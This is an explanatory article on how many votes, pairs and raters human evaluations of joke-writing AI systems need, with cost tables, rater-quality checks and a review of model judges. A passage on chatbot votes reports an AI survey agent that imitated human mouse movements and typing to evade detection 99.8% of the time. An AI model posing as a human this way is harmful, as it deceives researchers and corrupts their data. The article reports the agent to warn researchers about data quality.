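Three judgements look nearly sufficient on the first test and only half sufficient on the second. Kohli's explanation is that the first test depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few people can indicate roughly. The second test, identifying divided items, also depends on the less popular answers, which a small sample often misses. A second dataset, in which people judged whether conversations were safe, showed the same pattern, with three judgements achieving 90% of the benefit on the first test and 62% on the second. That task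 had only two possible answers, like a vote between two jokes, but the dataset also differed from the first in several other ways, and Kohli calls the comparison exploratory.

These percentages are somewhat optimistic for a researcher on a small budget. Kohli reduced the number of judgements only in the training data, and still used all 100 per item to decide when to stop training. The models could also learn from more than 2,000 items, whereas someone studying a single pair has only the votes on that pair. Disagreement calculated directly from an item's judgements correlated with the figure from all 100 people at 0.44 for three judgements, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty.

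For one pair of jokes, 100 votes estimate the share of people who prefer one joke to within about ten percentage points, and 20 votes to within about 22. If 70% of people prefer one joke, a majority of a 21-person panel will pick it 97% of the time, but a typical result from that panel is compatible with a true share anywhere from 50% to 90%.

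## How many pairs and raters a comparison of systems needs

The usual measure for comparing two systems, X and Y, is the vote-level win rate, the share of all votes that go to X. It doesn't require establishing which text is better in any single pair. Its error depends on the number of pairs, the number of votes per pair, and the number of different raters.

### Where the error comes from

The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. An estimate falls within two standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. For the win rate,

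variance = pair variance / N + vote variance / (N × K) + rater variance / R

where R is the number of different raters, each casting an equal share of the votes.

Pair variance arises because X does better on some headlines than on others. Suppose X's preference share averages 0.55 over all the headlines the researcher could have used, with a standard deviation of 0.2. X's joke usually gets between 35% and 75% of the vote, and the pair variance is 0.2², or 0.04. A random sample of headlines may happen to suit X, but averaging over N of them divides the pair variance by N.

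Vote variance comes from chance in who votes on each pair. If a vote counts as 1 when it goes to X and 0 otherwise, its variance on a pair with share p is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 on an evenly divided pair and 0.09 on a 90–10 pair. The average over all pairs is 0.55 × 0.45 minus the pair variance, or 0.2075. Every vote helps average out this noise, so the formula divides the vote variance by N × K.

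Rater variance comes from differences in taste. One person might choose X on 45% of headlines and another on 65%, because the second likes X's style more. This part of the error shrinks only with more raters, not with more headlines judged by the same few people.

### One thousand votes, spent three ways

The table applies the formula to 1,000 votes. It leaves out the rater term, which is reasonable if nearly every vote comes from a different person. The last column gives the statistical power, which here is the chance that a study finds a win rate for X significantly above 50% when X really is ahead.

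| Votes per pair | Pairs | Pair term | Vote term | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00021 | 0.016 | 89% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00020 | 0.00021 | 0.020 | 70% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00040 | 0.00021 | 0.025 | 53% |

Every row has the same number of votes, so the vote term stays the same and only the pair term changes. For this measure, a vote on a new pair therefore reduces the standard error more than another vote on an old one. Even a million votes on 100 pairs would leave the standard error at 0.020, about the same as with 1,000 votes on 200 pairs.

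The more raters agree, the less information a repeat vote on the same pair adds. If everyone prefers the same joke, a second vote adds none. With votes recorded as "X" or "Y", kappa equals the pair variance divided by the variance of a single vote, which is 0.04/0.2475, or 0.16, in this example. Collecting K votes per pair multiplies the variance of X's estimated vote share by 1 + (K − 1) × kappa, compared with collecting the same number of votes on separate pairs. With five votes per pair, the variance is 1.65 times as large, so 1,000 votes give the same precision as about 610 votes on separate pairs. If kappa is 0, as when 70% of people prefer X's joke on every headline, a repeat vote adds as much information as a vote on a new pair.

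A researcher who already has five votes per pair should count all of them instead of reducing them to majority labels. Suppose X's share is exactly 55% on each of 200 pairs. The 1,000 votes have an 89% chance of detecting X's lead, but the 200 majority labels have only a 75% chance. A label is more likely than a single vote to favour X (59% compared with 55%), but there are only a fifth as many labels.

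Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google tested the same trade-off on real ratings of machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Three professional translators marked the errors in every system's version of 181 documents, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often all the significant differences in one study had the same direction in another. For the same total number of ratings, rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, in both English to German and English to Chinese.

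### When repeat votes are worth buying

Adding new pairs is better than adding votes to existing pairs only if the researcher can get more pairs. A competition with 300 headlines has at most 300 pairs for any two systems, unless each system writes several jokes per headline. Once every pair has votes, any extra votes have to go to the same pairs.

The pair term also disappears if only the chosen headlines matter. For example, an editor deciding which system should have written last year's 100 newsletter jokes isn't generalising to other headlines. Ten votes on each of the 100 pairs is then a sensible design, and the 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 0.014.

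Cost can also favour repeat votes. If writing or commissioning a pair costs much more than a vote, the best number of votes per pair is roughly

K = √(cost of a pair / cost of a vote × vote variance / pair variance)

Suppose a comedian charges $5 for a joke to compare with a machine's, and each vote costs 25 cents. The cost ratio is 20 and the variance ratio is 5.2, so K should be about ten. A budget of $500 then pays for 66 pairs with ten votes each and gives a standard error of 0.030. With one vote per pair, the same budget pays for 95 pairs, but the standard error rises to 0.051. For machine-written jokes that cost almost nothing, the formula gives a K below one, which in practice means one vote per pair. Long stories may also be cheap to generate, but each vote on them is expensive because they take so long to read.

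### How many votes a given lead needs

The number of votes needed depends mostly on how far apart the systems are. The table shows how many votes give an 80% chance of detecting a lead at the usual 5% significance level. It again leaves out the rater term and uses a pair variance of 0.04. The rating gap is on the chess-style scale that leaderboards use.

| True win rate | Rating gap | Votes needed, one per pair | Votes needed, five per pair |
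|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 32,200 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 8,000 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 320 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 78 |

As with a single pair, halving a system's lead (its win rate minus 50%) roughly quadruples the votes needed. A few hundred votes are enough to show that one system is clearly funnier, but ranking two close competitors can take tens of thousands. Researchers should decide the smallest lead they care about before collecting votes. Detecting a 51% win rate takes 19,600 votes, which aren't worth paying for if a lead that small wouldn't matter to anyone.

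### Too few raters

These figures are too optimistic when a few people cast most of the votes. Suppose raters' personal win rates for X have a standard deviation of 0.1. With one vote on each of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.018 with 100 raters, 0.035 with ten and 0.060 with three. Three raters can't get the error below 0.058 however many pairs they judge, so they could not reliably detect a 55% win rate.

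Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, show how much a comparison can depend on whether the raters are treated as a sample. Eight language models summarised Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's summary of 290 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 scores. The researchers first used the usual method, averaging the three raters' scores and treating only the sentences as a sample, and found that 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant. None of the differences were significant when they treated the raters as a sample too.

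The raters disagreed about the models more than the models' average scores differed. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first when one rater was left out and last when another was. Differences in the raters' harshness don't explain these changes, because every rater scored every model.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters for the same 290 sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three raters. Even 27 is probably too low, because their figures match a calculation that treats the whole spread in the models' average scores as real, although disagreement among raters could have produced a spread that large by chance. Three people also give a poor estimate of how much raters vary in general. The raters gave scores instead of pairwise votes, but differences in taste would cause the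 same problem in votes between pairs of jokes.

Unequal workloads have the same effect as using fewer raters. If one person casts 500 of 1,000 votes and 49 others share the rest equally, the rater term is as large as it would be with about four raters with equal workloads. In the example above, the standard error would rise from 0.021 with equal workloads to 0.053. Limiting the number of votes per person prevents this.

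Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal workloads, though this made rankings more stable for English to German and less stable for English to Chinese. They attribute the Chinese result to raters who disagreed about individual documents but agreed about the systems overall. They found clearer evidence that the same person should rate every system's translation of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with assigning translations to raters freely. In a pairwise vote between two systems, the same person always judges both translations.

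### Studies that favour more raters per item

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that adding raters often helps more than adding items. They simulated tests that compared two models against human answers. Each simulated item had its own probability for each possible answer, based on a real dataset. The raters and model A each gave K answers per item with those probabilities, so model A imitated the raters perfectly. Model B used the same probabilities blended with random noise. The researchers then checked whether a test could detect that A was better, with totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500.

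The five sets of ratings covered toxic social media comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language judged by people in 21 countries, and two questions about job-related tweets. None involved jokes or pairs of texts. The table shows the smallest budget that separated the models when the blend was 30% noise. The number in parentheses is how many ratings per item gave the clearest result. "Most common answer" means how often the model's most frequent answer matched the raters'. "Full split" means how closely the model's mix of answers matched theirs.

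| Ratings | Most common answer | Full split |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, changes of job | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. But measures based on the most common answer mostly did best with one or two ratings per item, which agrees with the formula for win rates. As in Korn and Welty's simulations, more raters per item help mainly on measures that use the full split of answers.

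Measuring how raters split on a pair takes several votes per pair, because a single vote always looks unanimous. Suppose 60% of people prefer joke B, and one model judge predicts 60% while another predicts 90%. With one vote, B's observed share is either 100% or 0%, so the correct prediction misses it by 48 percentage points on average and the overconfident one by only 42. More single-vote pairs like this would only make the overconfident judge's lead look more certain. With five votes per pair, the average miss is 17 points for the correct prediction and 32 for the overconfident one.

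The win rate doesn't have this problem, because a single vote is a noisy estimate of a pair's preference share but is right on average, so the noise averages out over many pairs.

Extra ratings per item can even hide a difference between models if the test compares only the most common answers. In the simulation, model B gives as many answers per item as there are ratings, and its most common answer is often right despite the noise. With a total of 2,500 ratings of toxic comments and 20% noise, model A scored higher than B in 86% of simulated tests with one rating per item, 65% with ten and 41% with 100. The drop is partly because more ratings per item leave fewer items, and tests with few items often end in ties. Adding raters brought almost no benefit even when the test compared the full split of answers, a measure that is supposed to reward more raters. A scored higher in 86% of those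 tests with one rating per item and 87% with 250.

Some of these results also rest on very few items. At 120 ratings per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments. Eight can be enough in the simulation because model B's probabilities are further from the raters' on every item. With real joke-writing systems, the better system varies from headline to headline, so results on eight headlines would be a poor guide to results on others. Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they said was beyond their budget.

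A companion study covers numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to separate two models by their average error. The much smaller budgets in *Forest vs Tree* are consistent with this, because the two studies simulated different kinds and sizes of difference between models.

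Homan and colleagues also counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters. On this measure, which resembles a win rate on majority labels, adding items helped more than adding raters. A small error in an item's average rating rarely changes which model is closer, so further ratings of the same item add little.

### When the same people rate many items

Both sets of simulations treat ratings as independent. In practice, a strict rater is strict on every item, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 from different people.

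Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the original toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Separating the models by how often they matched the most common answer took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together. One rating per item was best in both cases.

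The chatbot safety data, in which all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, showed a larger effect. With 20% noise, 25,000 ratings were enough to separate the models on the same measure when the simulation didn't account for who the raters were, but even 50,000 weren't enough when it did.

The follow-up also weakens the rule that measures of the most common answer need only one rating per item. The best number of ratings per item was 40 for the chatbot data with 30% noise and 100 for the offensive-language data, compared with one and two in *Forest vs Tree*. The two studies generated ratings and added noise differently, which may explain the change. The budgets also changed, from 1,000 to 5,000 ratings for the chatbot data. A researcher planning a humour study therefore shouldn't copy any of these totals. They could estimate all three variances for their own jokes and raters from a small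 pilot with several votes per pair and many pairs per rater.

### A nine-way tie for funniest

The MWAHAHA competition shows what these numbers mean for a ranking of joke-writing systems. 37 teams submitted systems that wrote jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, and captions for GIFs (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, 2026). The organisers also entered a baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, which tied for first place in every subtask.

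According to MWAHAHA's *Results* page, the votes came from volunteers on a public website and paid raters from Prolific. Voting ran from 3 to 21 February 2026, and Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, told entrants that they could not vote. The organisers fitted Bradley-Terry ratings and calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping. This means repeatedly drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ratings each time to see how much they vary. If the draw picks single votes, the intervals leave out most of the rater term, which drawing whole raters with all their votes would include.

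*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings for the jokes. Each language had 300 prompts, mostly headlines. Nine of the 33 English systems tied for first, with ratings from 1034 to 1081. The next system, at 1029, ranked second, though it was only five points below the lowest of the nine. The votes may be too few to separate system A from B or B from C, yet enough to separate A from C.

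A 40-point gap means the better system wins about 56% of votes. Detecting this gap with 80% power takes about 600 direct votes between the two systems, each on a different pair, calculated as in the table of leads. With only 300 prompts, some pairs need repeat votes, which raises the total to about 725 if the pair variance is 0.04.

In a tournament, each system needs about 1,200 votes against opponents of similar strength, because both ratings in a comparison contain error. For 33 systems that makes about 20,000 votes, since each vote involves two systems. Systems can be compared through shared opponents, which avoids the need to collect 600 direct votes for each of the 528 possible match-ups, or about 317,000 in total.

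The published intervals suggest that the competition had about half as many votes as it needed to detect a 40-point gap in English. When opponents are about equally strong, a rating's standard error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes on that system. Tikhonov and Ivanov, whose system tied for first in English and Chinese, report an English rating of 1041 with an interval from 1009 to 1064. That implies a standard error of 14 points and about 600 votes on their system. Their intervals in Spanish and Chinese imply about 400 and 200 votes. The actual counts would be higher if many opponents were much weaker, because lopsided match-ups provide less information about a rating.

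With 600 votes per system, an ordinary significance test would have about an even chance of detecting a true 40-point gap. The competition used a stricter rule, which separated two systems only if their confidence intervals did not overlap. With intervals this wide, the observed gap must be about 55 points, compared with 39 for the ordinary test, so a true 40-point gap would be detected only about 22% of the time. But the stricter rule produces fewer false differences across the 528 comparisons. If all 33 systems were equally funny, the ordinary test would produce about 26 false differences and the overlap rule about three.

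The trial round had even less power in some subtasks. *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) reports a six-way tie for first among Chinese systems with ratings from 980 to 1250. A 270-point gap means the higher-rated system would be expected to win about 83% of votes, but the intervals of the highest and lowest of the six overlapped by two points. The organisers also kept only each participant's highest-rated submission, which favours people who enter many. If someone enters ten equally good systems and each rating has a standard error of 18 points, the highest rating will be about 28 points too high on average.

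A tie for first place therefore doesn't mean that the systems are equally funny. Šuppa and colleagues' system planned each joke, wrote twelve candidates, criticised them and picked the best. In English it rated 36 points below the baseline. If both ratings had the same standard error as Tikhonov and Ivanov's, its true position was probably between 75 points behind and 3 points ahead, which nearly rules out a useful advantage. In Spanish it rated 42 points above the baseline, and the same calculation gives a range from 6 points behind to 90 ahead, where it would win 63% of votes. Neither result isolates the effect of the extra steps, because the submitted system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the baseline used Gemini. Measuring that effect would require votes between jokes from the same model with and without the extra steps.

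## Rater quality, cost and model judges

The vote counts so far assume that raters read both texts before they choose. Suppose instead that a fraction c of raters click at random. Half of their votes go to each text, so a text with preference share p gets, on average, this share of the votes:

(1 − c)p + c/2

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the result is 0.49 + 0.15, or 64%. The favourite's margin above 50% shrinks from 20 points to 14.

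If a share c of the votes is careless, the number needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − c)², which is two here, because halving a margin quadruples the votes needed. A majority needs 33 votes instead of 17 to be right about this pair 95% of the time, and detecting a 55% win rate between two systems takes about 1,590 votes instead of 780. If the researcher could recognise and discard the careless votes, about 24 votes would leave 17 careful ones, so good checks would reduce the number needed from 33 to about 24.

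The usual level of carelessness is probably lower. Justin Sulik, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. At 10%, a study needs 23% more votes. A study can't work out c from the tally alone, because 64% could equally be the true share among careful raters.

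The formula also covers raters who always click left, as long as the positions are random, but not those who favour the longer joke.

### Catching careless raters

A qualification task screens raters before the study starts. For jokes it should test comprehension, for example by asking for the two meanings of "fine" in the library pun. It shouldn't test taste, because choosing raters who agree, as *HumorGen* did, raises agreement without making anyone more careful.

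Crowd raters can know enough English to follow an instruction such as "click left" but too little to understand the puns in a text. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment platform CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data, which many researchers had taken for bots. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian English name, such as "brinjal". Video interviews confirmed that the suspected bots were people abroad, some of whom spoke little English.

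Attention checks are items with a known answer hidden among the real ones. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three in every bundle of 30 posts, each telling participants which label to select. It excluded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. The same rule would be weak for votes on pairs, because someone clicking at random has a 50% chance of passing each two-way check, and so a 50% chance of passing at least two of the three. With ten checks and up to two failures allowed, about 5% of random clickers would pass.

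Excluding raters after one failed check is too strict, since attentive people also have lapses. A rater who fails one check in twenty has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten, but only about a 1% chance of failing three or more.

Researchers can also repeat some pairs later with the positions swapped. A rater who always clicks left will contradict themselves every time, and one who clicks at random will do so half the time. But careful raters also change their minds about close pairs. If a careful rater repeats 80% of their choices, a rule requiring at least eight matches out of ten would exclude them 32% of the time. Repeats therefore work better on pairs where one text is clearly better.

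Voting times reveal some careless raters. A rater who reads about 240 words a minute needs around 12 seconds to read a headline and two 20-word jokes, so a two-second vote is suspicious. A maximum time is less useful, because it mainly penalises slow readers.

None of these checks is enough alone. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method reliably solved the problem. Researchers should set their exclusion rules before they see the votes, because otherwise they could pick the rule that makes their own system win.

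### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Instead of excluding raters, a researcher can give some votes more weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining several doctors' assessments of the same patients when nobody knew the right answers. Applied to pairs of jokes, a simple version works like this:

1. Use the majority label on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
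2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their votes that match the labels.
3. Recalculate the labels, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). This is 0 for a rater who guesses at random, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time and 2.20 for one who is right 90% of the time. Suppose the three raters who chose joke B about the library are each right 60% of the time and the two who chose joke A are each right 90% of the time. The votes for B multiply its odds by 1.5³, or 3.4, and the votes for A multiply its odds by 9², or 81. The method therefore gives A a 96% chance of being the right answer, although B won the vote. Dawid and Skene's full version uses such probabilities throughout instead of definite labels, and it estimates a separate error rate for each possible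 answer.

Crowd-BT, published in 2013, adds rater accuracy to Bradley-Terry ratings. If the ratings predict that a joke wins with probability p, a rater with reliability η votes for it with probability

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

A rater who clicks at random on a fraction c of pairs has reliability η = 1 − c/2, which gives the careless-rater formula. For example, clicking at random 30% of the time gives a reliability of 0.85. The model estimates the jokes' ratings and the raters' reliabilities together, so a rater who often votes against jokes that other raters favor loses influence.

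That is also the weakness of both methods for questions of taste. Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs, half of which pair a pun with a dark joke. Seven raters always prefer the pun and three the dark joke, while all ten agree on the other 50 pairs. The three agree with the majority label on half the pairs, as a coin flipper would on average, so they get a weight of zero. The method then gives near-certainty that the pun is better, even though 30% of the raters consistently disagree.

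It can also pick the wrong winner. If the three dark-humour fans and three of the other seven raters prefer one joke in a new pair, that joke has six of the ten votes. But the method ignores the three fans' votes, so the other joke wins by four votes to three.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of rater apart by checking how often the low-scoring raters agree with one another. Coin flippers agree half the time, whereas these three fans agree every time. It is safer to estimate accuracy only from questions with right answers, such as attention checks.

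### Votes cast with a chatbot

A vote from a language model distorts the result more than a random vote, because the same model tends to make the same choice each time. Suppose 55% of people prefer joke B, but 10% of the votes come from a model that always picks A. B's share falls to 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, so A wins if there are enough votes. If that 10% were random instead, B would still have 54.5%. Model votes are especially misleading when a researcher uses the labels to test a model judge, since they raise the judge's agreement with the "human" labels.

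*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who use a chatbot for help, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a recruitment platform. Evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

Crowd workers have often used chatbots for writing tasks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise text. In their own survey of 250 people in mid-2025, Xu and Malkin found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

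The best evidence on ordinary platform work is more reassuring. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions on one platform. Only 1% of submissions involved AI help, with no detectable increase over more than three years, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Because 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, limiting the votes per person also limits the number of AI-assisted votes. The true rate could be higher, because workers who cheat often may be less willing to donate their histories, and the histories don't cover other chatbots.

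AI agents can get past the usual checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. It imitated mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. Rothschild and colleagues object that passing checks in a single survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

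Estimates of how often AI agents take surveys differ. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, about 2% of verified humans failed the AI-detection tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science. A study funded by Prolific flagged as AI fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Its detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector.

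Votes are harder to check for AI use than written answers because a click contains no text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers had noticed workers using language models, most often from an AI-like writing style. Half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's study involved fixed-choice answers, which the platform's detector doesn't cover. Ordinary attention checks don't help much either, since language models can answer them easily. The remaining clues come from workers' behaviour. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of an item.

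### Scoring raters without knowing the right answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a test that needs only the votes and a language model's answers. The model votes on the pairs, and the researcher groups them by whether the model chose left or right. Within each group, a rater gains a point for giving the same answer as another rater on the same pair, and loses a point if their answer matches the other rater's answer on a different pair. The rater's score is the average over many comparisons.

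Suppose the model picked the left joke on every pair in one group. On half of these pairs 90% of people agree with it, and on the other half only 50% do. Two honest raters give the same answer to the same pair 66% of the time, and their answers to different pairs match 58% of the time, so their expected score is the difference, 0.08. Someone who copies the model always votes left, which matches an honest rater's vote 70% of the time whether the pair is the same or different. The copier's expected score is therefore zero, as is that of someone who clicks at random.

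The method works best when raters who cheat use the same model as the researcher. When they did so in tests on two subjective labelling tasks with five models, human answers contained more shared information than the models' answers. The method is meant for raters who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest, and it may miss raters who mix their own judgement with the model's in more complicated ways. The tests used simulated cheats.

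With jokes, even honest raters score zero if people split in the same proportion on every pair in a group. The score can also make a minority taste look like cheating, because it rewards agreement with others. Dawid and Skene's method can have the same problem.

### What votes cost

The cost of collecting K usable votes on a pair is

K × hourly wage × seconds per vote / 3,600 × (1 + platform fee) / (1 − share of votes discarded)

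Chen and colleagues paid $16 an hour and collected three votes per comparison. The table uses their wage and assumes that the platform's fee is one-third of the wage and that 10% of votes are paid for but discarded. Paying for discarded work is realistic, since Guntuku found that platforms' customers nearly always paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when the instructions prohibited AI.

| What the votes are for | Joke pairs, 30 seconds | Story pairs, 5 minutes |
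|---|---|---|
| One usable vote | $0.20 | $1.98 |
| Three votes on one pair | $0.59 | $5.93 |
| 17 votes on one pair | $3.36 | $33.58 |
| 780 votes, to detect a 55% win rate | $154 | $1,541 |
| 19,600 votes, to detect a 51% win rate | $3,872 | $38,716 |

Human votes on jokes are cheap enough that many researchers could afford far more than they collect. Votes on stories cost ten times as much because raters spend ten times as long on them. With $500 and one vote per pair, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate as low as about 53% for jokes and about 59% for stories.

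Checks also cost money. If three in every 30 items are checks, and each takes as long as a vote, they use about a tenth of the raters' time. Even checks that caught every random clicker would then save money only if more than about 9% of raters were careless, which is near the top of Sulik's range. Checks are still worth including to protect against a bad batch of raters. For stories, a quick question about the plot after each pair costs much less than an extra pair.

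### Choosing which systems to compare

A researcher can save votes by comparing systems that are close in quality. The information one vote gives about the gap between two Bradley-Terry ratings is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first system wins. A vote on an even match therefore gives almost three times as much information as a vote on a match that one system wins 90% of the time. Active sampling uses the votes so far to choose the next comparison, and Crowd-BT includes a method for this. Similarly, a researcher can stop collecting votes on a pair early if the winner is clear.

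A Swiss tournament is a simple form of active sampling. In each round of *HumorRank*, a program sorted the systems by their provisional scores and paired each with a system that had a similar score and that it had been compared with least often. Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to all the results then gave the final ranking. With nine systems, comparing every pair takes 36 comparisons per headline, while three Swiss rounds take 12 and two take eight.

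A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, cast the votes on two sets of prompts. On both sets, three rounds put 33 of the 36 match-ups in the same order as the full tournament, and two rounds put 31. GPT-5 stayed first and the same two systems stayed last throughout. This is a good result for a third of the votes, but a random third might have done as well, so it doesn't show how much the pairing helped.

The Swiss schedule also moved some ratings by more than their stated margins of error. On the headlines from MWAHAHA, three rounds raised GPT OSS 120B from 1015 to 1077 and lowered HumorGen-7B, a model trained to write jokes, from 1093 to 1042. For each system, the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This may be because some systems do better against particular opponents than their ratings predict, so changing the opponents changes the rating.

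Raw win rates are misleading under a Swiss schedule, because good systems meet stronger opponents. HumorGen-7B won 64% of its comparisons and came fifth, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won 53% and came third.

### Using a model as the judge

The full *HumorRank* tournaments needed 25,200 comparisons. Collecting one human vote on each would have cost about $5,000 and taken 210 hours of raters' time. The Llama judge took about 48 hours on a data-centre chip that rents for a few dollars an hour.

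The researchers needed several attempts to get usable judgements from Llama. When it scored jokes on four criteria, which they combined into a score out of 100, 88.5% of the jokes got exactly 70. For 31% of headlines, every joke got the same score. On a scale from 1 to 20, 83% of scores fell between 13 and 16. Pairwise voting avoided this clustering, but an early prompt that encouraged long reasoning produced ties on about 62% of pairs. In the final prompt, the researchers told the judge to trust its first impression, declare a tie only if the jokes were truly equal, and give its reasons using categories from a linguistic theory of humour.

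The researchers rejected four other judges for favouring their own jokes. The table compares how often each of the four chose its own jokes with how often the Llama judge chose them.

| Model | Wins from itself | Wins from the Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% |

GPT-5's figure is weak evidence of favouritism, since another judge also rated its jokes the best. Gemini's figure is much more suspicious. The self-judging tests used only five or ten headlines, so all the figures in the first column are rough.

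The researchers then had a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, repeat every comparison. The two judges agreed on 83% of pairs and ranked the systems almost identically, but they could share preferences that people don't have.

The check against people is hard to interpret. Three master's students voted on 90 pairs chosen by the researchers, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416. Adding the Llama judge as a fourth rater made it 0.432. But the researchers describe recording each vote as the name of the winning model, not as the first or second joke. Chance agreement is then calculated as if a rater could name any of the nine models, although each pair offers only two. If all nine models won equally often, raters who flipped coins would have an alpha of about 0.44.

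If the researchers recorded the votes this way, an alpha of 0.416 means that two students agreed on only about 48% of pairs, no better than chance. If they instead recorded each vote as first or second joke, it means two students agreed on about 71%. The first method could also explain why *HumorGen* reported an alpha far higher than its raw agreement implied.

*HumorRank* also reports no significant difference between how well the judge agreed with two of the students and how well those two agreed with each other. In a sample this small, that doesn't show the judge is as good as a person. Showing that would require a test whose null hypothesis is that the judge is worse.

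### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that compares a model with human raters. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks, on each item, whether that rater or the model agrees better with the remaining raters. The researcher then calculates how often each does at least as well as the other.

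The model beats that rater if its figure is significantly higher than the rater's figure minus an allowance for the extra cost of human work. A model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues tried ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

The allowance is a problem when raters barely agree. Suppose there are three raters and 60% of people prefer the favourite in every pair. On this measure, a person's advantage over a program that picks at random is only 0.02. With an allowance of 0.1, that program would pass if there were enough pairs.

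*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for studies in which different people rate different items, as is usual with crowdworkers. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human answers for each, then replaces one with the model's answer. The model passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, but questions with only two possible answers, such as pairwise votes, need more.

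With a standard prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a set about persuasiveness. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

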